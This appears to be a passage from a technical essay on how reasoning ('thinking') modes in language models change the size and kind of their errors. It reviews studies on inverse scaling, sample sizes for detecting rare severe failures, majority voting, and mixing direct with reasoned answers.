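Zhao and colleagues also added false background information to the questions and concluded that thinking amplifies the damage. Two false statements lowered Qwen's accuracy from 96.2% to 77.0% with thinking, and from 86.4% to 74.9% without. The loss was larger with thinking, but the thinking model was still slightly more accurate. Hunyuan did worse with thinking only when it was given two false statements, and then by about one percentage point. The drop that the researchers call catastrophic is a loss of accuracy.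 It doesn't show that thinking makes individual errors more severe, because a wrong answer on a science quiz is no worse with thinking than without it.

The clearest cases of reasoning creating errors come from very easy questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant details such as a 61% probability that the fruits were of certain varieties, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with thinking off, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning traces grew longer. When the irrelevant details were snippets of computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

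In another version, the researchers disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. One question describes a room of *n* people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. The models often identified the paradox in their traces and then applied its complicated solution. The students who answered 16 cm in Brunswik's experiment made the same kind of mistake. Such an error could be large. Someone who gave the standard answer to the birthday problem, 23, would be off by 22 here. However, Gema and colleagues scored the answers only as right or wrong.

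They also designed these questions to make longer reasoning fail, after finding that it did not hurt performance on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The results show that a reasoning trace can lead a model to get an easy question wrong, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### When the kind of failure changes

Reasoning can also replace one kind of failure with another. In *IndustryCode*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 579 programming problems from industrial software, in fields such as finance and aerospace, and sorted the failures by cause. For one model, Doubao-1.6, switching thinking on reduced reasoning failures from 11.8% to 0.8%, but "context confusion", in which the model mixed parts of its trace into the final code, rose from 1.9% to 29.2%.

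Its overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 24.4% of the problems without thinking to 27.7% with it, so a reader who saw only these figures would miss the change almost entirely.

The new failures may be less dangerous than the old ones. Code with stray sentences in it usually won't run, so the programmer finds out at once, whereas code based on faulty reasoning may run and give a wrong result that someone then uses. But code that won't run could also stop an automated system that depends on it. Zeng and colleagues did not rate severity, so their figures don't show which kind of failure is worse.

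It is unclear what the percentages are shares of. The six causes add up to 43.0% without thinking and 84.1% with it, and neither total equals 100% or the share of problems the model failed. The percentages also describe only one model. Thinking versions of other models did better or worse than the ordinary versions, depending on the model and the programming language. For instance, Kimi-K2's thinking version solved 25.3% of the C++ problems, compared with 54.3% for the ordinary version.

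Some serious errors don't depend on the trace. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how strongly a source influenced a model's answer when its statistics were valid and when they were impossible. The study tested three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off. In both modes, sources with impossible statistics had almost the same influence as sources with valid ones, with a difference of at most 0.03 on the study's index. Sources with a visibly dubious method had almost no influence in either mode. A calculation could have exposed the impossible numbers, but turning thinking on didn't lead the models to reject the source.

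### Estimates that lean on the wrong evidence

Gema and colleagues also ran a test with numerical answers, using the same model weights in both modes. They described 500 students by their daily habits, such as hours of study and sleep, and asked models to predict each student's grade from 0 to 10. The main measure was root-mean-square error.

When the researchers asked for more reasoning, predictions became worse for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini. Predictions improved for Qwen3-32B, and results for the remaining models were mixed, noisy or flat. When the models chose the length of their own traces, most showed no clear trend. These results don't show that reasoning generally makes estimates worse.

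Opus 4's predictions show what went wrong in one of the bad cases. The real grades correlated with hours of study (.73) but barely with hours of sleep (−.10).

| Correlation of Opus 4's predictions with | Thinking off | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study | .43 | .22 |
| Hours of sleep | .30 | .57 |
| The real grades | .30 | .14 |

With more reasoning, the model relied less on studying and more on sleep to predict grades. It is easy to write a convincing argument that sleep improves grades, and the model had no data to test it against. When the prompt included 16 students with their grades, the correlation between the model's predictions and the real grades was .64 without reasoning and still .62 with the most reasoning.

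A root-mean-square error can rise because a few predictions are very wrong or because many are slightly worse. The correlations suggest the second, because a model that puts too much weight on sleep will misjudge every student who sleeps unusually much or little. Grades also run only from 0 to 10, which rules out the thousandfold errors that Brunswik saw.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested a broader range of uncertain judgments, including forecasts of one-off events and moral dilemmas. Seven models answered 45 questions at five lengths of reasoning, from none to unlimited. On the highly uncertain questions, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 26). Comparable questions with definite answers showed no such loss. Bogdan assigned the lengths at random, so differences in difficulty can't explain the effect.

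The effect was clear in the mid-sized and larger open models, weaker in the two frontier models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. Accuracy on an open-ended dilemma depends heavily on the scoring rules, and it again measures how often the models failed, not how badly.

### How many runs a rare failure needs

Even a perfect measure of severity would be of little use with too few answers. If a model has a probability *p* of failing badly each time it answers a question, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance to 5%:

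(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 30 runs without a failure, the model could still fail about one time in ten.

| Runs of one question | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 26% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.0% |
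| 350 | 0.9% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

In most of the experiments on consistency and agreement, the number of answers per question falls within the range of the first three rows. Even with 350 answers per question, Fortuna and Bertalanič would more likely than not miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers.

Pooling results across questions bounds only the average failure rate. If a model answered 6,828 questions once each, the number Zhao and colleagues used, and never failed badly, its average rate of bad failures on similar questions would probably be below 1 in 2,300. It could still fail badly and often on a few of them.

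Comparing two modes takes far more runs than checking one. Suppose direct answers fail severely once in 1,000 times and reasoning doubles that rate. An experimenter would need about 23,500 independent answers in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 30 answers per mode, the experimenter would most likely see no severe failures in either.

Seismologists reduce this problem by estimating the frequency of large earthquakes from the many small ones. Wang tried the same with language models, using errors on easy questions to predict how many errors rated 3 or worse each model would make on the hardest ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance, but only 4 of 21 were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were all too low. Small errors are therefore a poor substitute for a large sample, perhaps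 partly because severe errors are often of a different kind. Human raters classed 39% of the most severe errors as fabrications, but none of the mildest.

With a sample that large, the grader's mistakes matter as well. If one answer in 1,000 is a severe failure, and a grader wrongly marks 1% of the others as severe, only about one in eleven of the flagged answers will be a real failure, so people would have to check them. Most of this work is unnecessary for questions with numerical answers, because a program can calculate how far each answer is from the correct one.

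## Which error profile is better, and what can correct it

Suppose a large enough experiment showed that reasoning changes a model from judge A, who is nearly always a little off, into judge B, who is exactly right 95% of the time and often far off otherwise. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm small and large errors do, and on whether anyone can catch the large ones in time.

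### What an error costs

| Cost of an error | Average for judge A | Average for judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Its size | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Its square | 100 | 100 |
| The amount by which it exceeds 30 | 0.008 | 0.67 |

An importer who loses a fixed sum for every crate too many or too few should prefer B, whose errors cost less than a quarter as much as A's. An engineer who builds in a safety margin of 30 pays only for the part of an error beyond that margin, so B's errors cost almost 90 times as much as A's. If the cost grows with the square of the error, both judges' errors cost the same.

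Most benchmarks penalize all wrong answers equally. This makes B look even better, because A is almost never exactly right, so an engineer relying on a benchmark score could easily choose the wrong judge.

### Asking nine times

These figures assume that the judge answers once and nobody checks. Suppose nine independent copies of B answer each question and we take the median (the middle value). The median is wrong only if at least five copies err in the same direction, which happens at most about 0.003% of the time. The median of nine copies of A is still off almost every time, and its error has a standard deviation of about 4.

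Averaging would lower the root-mean-square error of both judges to 3.3, but it would waste B's advantage. A single wrong copy makes the average inexact, so B's average would be inexact 37% of the time.

But if all nine copies of B make the same errors on the same questions, the median is inexact 5% of the time, just like a single copy. Real samples usually fall between these extremes. By a formula in *Odds Law* (2026), if the correctness of *n* voters has a correlation of γ, their votes cluster about as tightly as those of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, nine votes are equivalent to five independent ones, and a thousand to about ten. At 0.5, nine are equivalent to fewer than two.

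Which answer wins depends on more than the correlation. With two possible answers, a large vote picks the wrong one on questions where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. With more options, the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. The collision index, the chance that two wrong answers match, therefore matters for voting.

Hägele and colleagues tested repetition by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. They averaged the probabilities the model gave each option across groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. So if variance makes up 60% of a model's error, averaging 32 answers removes about 58% of the error, and more answers can remove at most another 2%. They also point out that averaging is impractical for an agent that can't undo its actions.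 With payments, for example, someone would have to compare drafts of the order before any money is sent.

### How much voting corrects

If reasoning makes wrong answers agree, voting should help reasoning models less. In Althoubi's results, however, voting removed a similar or larger share of errors for reasoning models than for the others. On MATH-500, taking the most common of eight answers removed 31% of Qwen3-8B's errors with thinking on and 32% with it off. Accuracy rose less with thinking on (1.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0) because the model had fewer errors to remove (5.2% of answers, compared with 15.6%). Across all eight models, voting removed about a quarter of the errors on this benchmark, whether or not the models reasoned. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% of errors for reasoning models and 9% for the others.

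Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning makes wrong answers agree more, but also leaves fewer problems on which most of the eight answers are wrong. With the same weights, thinking cut the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6%. On the other problems, voting nearly always gives the right answer, however the wrong answers are distributed.

That can explain the equal shares only if these problems declined faster than errors overall. On MATH-500 they declined only slightly faster. For the 8B model, they fell by a factor of 3.4 and errors by a factor of 3.0. The data also don't clearly show that agreement does harm. When only a minority of answers were right, voting still picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

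Voting can also make a correct answer less likely. Bahuguna compared the most common of 64 answers with a single answer on GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a large vote will almost always select the wrong one. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen, because voting helped a lot on some of the other questions.

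A large vote therefore makes the model nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a question that it would otherwise get wrong only some of the time. But both of Bahuguna's models are small, and Llama barely did better than guessing.

With stronger models, voting has less to correct. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes a test in which models answered 1,037 questions from the US law school admission exam five times each. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 first answers and made no correct ones wrong. When the model was wrong, it typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. Eighteen is a small share of the questions, but it could be a fair share of a strong model's mistakes. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, voting changed far more answers, correcting 98 and making 58 correct ones wrong.

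Asking different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because nobody knows beforehand which model will be best.

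Extra computing power can also be spent on one longer trace instead of on voting across several samples. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two options mathematically, without an experiment. In one example, a single trace fails 16% of the time, and further thinking cannot bring this below 8%. Voting beats the longer trace when the correlation between the samples' failures is 0 or 0.2, and loses when it is 0.5 or 0.8.

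In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, combining several direct verdicts raised the average accuracy of their largest judge from 79.1% to 80.0%, with three times the computation. Turning thinking on raised it to 89.7% with 1.8 times the computation. The direct judge must have made mostly the same errors each time, and reasoning corrected many of them.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Giving confident answers more weight in a vote may help slightly, but it seldom changes the result. Althoubi tested seven kinds of weighting with eight models on five benchmarks. After correcting for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting. Before the correction, five seemed to be, but chance alone could have produced 14. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

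A confidence signal can improve a vote only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. Bahuguna measured the odds Qwen2.5-7B assigned to its chosen option over the next most likely one. Across all questions pooled, these odds were above 22,000 to one for 82% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. Within a single question, Bahuguna found no clear difference between right and wrong answers. The signal seems to carry some information about which questions the model can answer, but not about which of its conflicting answers to trust.

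Iwase and colleagues had more success by giving more weight to an answer if the model reached it again after rewriting the last quarter of its trace, a check that takes extra computation. Their method typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to reach the accuracy at which plain voting levels off.

They also proved when the method works if there are only two candidate answers. In a large plain vote, the right answer needs more than half of the votes. With their weighting, its share only has to exceed

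*r*_wrong / (*r*_right + *r*_wrong)

where *r*_right and *r*_wrong are the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of science olympiad problems, these rates averaged 66% and 22%, which would lower the threshold to about 25%. But on a question where the wrong answer comes back as reliably as the right one, the threshold is still one half.

### Checks that fail for different reasons

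In both voting and rewriting, a model does the same kind of work again. A check is more useful if it fails for different reasons than the trace does.

For example, a calculator tool would prevent most of the calculation mistakes that Herambourg and colleagues found in chatbots' answers. But it would not correct a wrong formula, and the highway engineers still wrote faulty formulas even though they had calculators.

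We can run a range check without knowing the method, as long as we know which answers are plausible. Suppose we could recognize any answer that is off by more than 30, and asked the judge again whenever we saw one. Judge A's root-mean-square error would barely change, from 10 to 9.9, but B's would fall to 2.7, and we would reject only about 2.5% of B's answers. This improvement depends on B's errors varying between attempts. If the same bad answer kept coming back, we would at least know not to use it. The engineer who wrote .8 for .08 could have caught his mistake this way, because it pushed some of his answers off the scale he had intended.

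An intuitive estimate can supply the range. Suppose A and B both answer and their errors are independent. When their answers differ by more than 30, B's answer is inexact about 90% of the time. Checking for such differences catches about half of B's inexact answers. A is almost never very wrong, so it is a good check on B even though it would be a poor substitute.

Rewording the question can miss many errors because models often repeat the same wrong answer. Bahuguna cites research by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several equivalent versions. For 60% of the errors, the models' answers were at least 80% consistent across the versions. The two models also shared these consistent errors 3.5 times as often as expected by chance.

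### Mixing direct and reasoned answers

Using A to check B is a simple form of quasi-rational judgment, Hammond's term for a mixture of intuition and analysis. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, tested another form, averaging the answers of people who judged intuitively with those of people who judged analytically. In the first of three experiments, 152 people dated 40 historical events. The intuitive group had seven seconds per question and was told not to think consciously about the answer. The analytical group had unlimited time and was told to ignore first impressions. A third group had no special instructions.

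| Who answered | Average error of one person | Average error of a group of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 190 years | 88 years |
| Intuitive | 203 years | 82 years |
| Half of each | 197 years | 52 years |

The mixed groups did best because their members' errors canceled out more often. On average, errors correlated at .18 between two analytical people, .07 between two intuitive people, and −.03 between one of each. Mixed groups also did best at forecasting football matches and judging people's weight from photographs. The instructions apparently changed how people erred, although Forst and Glöckner found little sign that such instructions change the underlying process. Keck and Tang measured average errors, so we can't tell whether mixing also protects against rare, large ones.

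The same idea can work with a language model only if its two modes fail on different questions. Tang found that thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on puzzles about social intent and lowered it by the same amount on puzzles about everyday physics. But these figures are consistent with only about 15 responses per category, so each change may amount to four responses.

Recent papers have tested several mixtures of reasoning and direct answering. *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question once with reasoning and once without. If the answers differed, the model saw both and reasoned again. *DART* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) drew two direct answers and turned reasoning on only if they disagreed. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several mixtures, including a prompt that lets the model decide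 how much to think. The table shows accuracy for that prompt and for the other two methods.

| Test | Direct only | Reasoning only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, four maths benchmarks | 69.0% | 82.1% | 87.6% |
| Lee and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 76.6% | 85.6% | 88.2% |
| Ning and colleagues: Kimi-K2.5, five benchmarks | 72.3% | 73.9% | 80.8% |
| Ning and colleagues: Seed-OSS-36B, five benchmarks | 27.0% | 51.5% | 46.3% |
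| Ning and colleagues: Qwen3.5-2B, five benchmarks | 18.7% | 11.8% | 13.2% |

More computation alone does not explain the gain that Wu and colleagues report, because a vote among three reasoned answers scored only 84.6%. They argue that reasoning and answering directly produce different errors. For a 7B model on MATH-500, two matching answers were wrong 5.2% of the time when both were reasoned and 3.7% of the time when one was reasoned and the other direct. However, direct answers were right less often, so the matches that included one probably came from easier problems, where errors are rarer anyway.

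Lee and colleagues' method mainly saves computation. On MATH-500, the two direct answers agreed on 78% of the problems, and the model used 67% fewer thinking tokens than if it had always reasoned. The gain in accuracy could be due to chance. They report much larger gains on programming, up to 22.5 points, but they compared the two drafts by running them on the benchmark's own tests. A programmer without those tests could not expect the same gains.

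Accepting two matching direct answers lets through any error that the direct mode repeats. Althoubi's data suggest that this risk is no greater than with two reasoned answers. For both sizes of Qwen3, agreement distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better with thinking off, though not on every benchmark.

A mixture does not always help. In Ning and colleagues' results, Seed-OSS-36B did better when it always reasoned, and the smallest model did best when it never reasoned. *You Only Think Once* (2026) describes a more adaptive method for models that read images. The model first gives short direct answers, then writes one trace if a measure of its internal state gives those answers too little support. The software monitors the trace and abandons it if it seems to be failing. A 2-billion-parameter model reached 41.2% this way, compared with 36.5% when it always reasoned and 30.5%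 with a vote among eight samples.

*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) confirms that turning thinking off doesn't reliably produce direct answers. Some of these mixtures may therefore combine short analysis with long analysis, and so be further from Hammond's idea than they look.

They resemble it more in how they switch. Hammond expected people to change their approach when it fails, and here the sign of failure is disagreement or lack of support. But all of these tests scored answers only as right or wrong. To test the use of intuition that Brunswik's contrast suggests, researchers could ask a model for a direct and a reasoned estimate of the same quantity, then measure how often a wide gap between them reveals a very large error.
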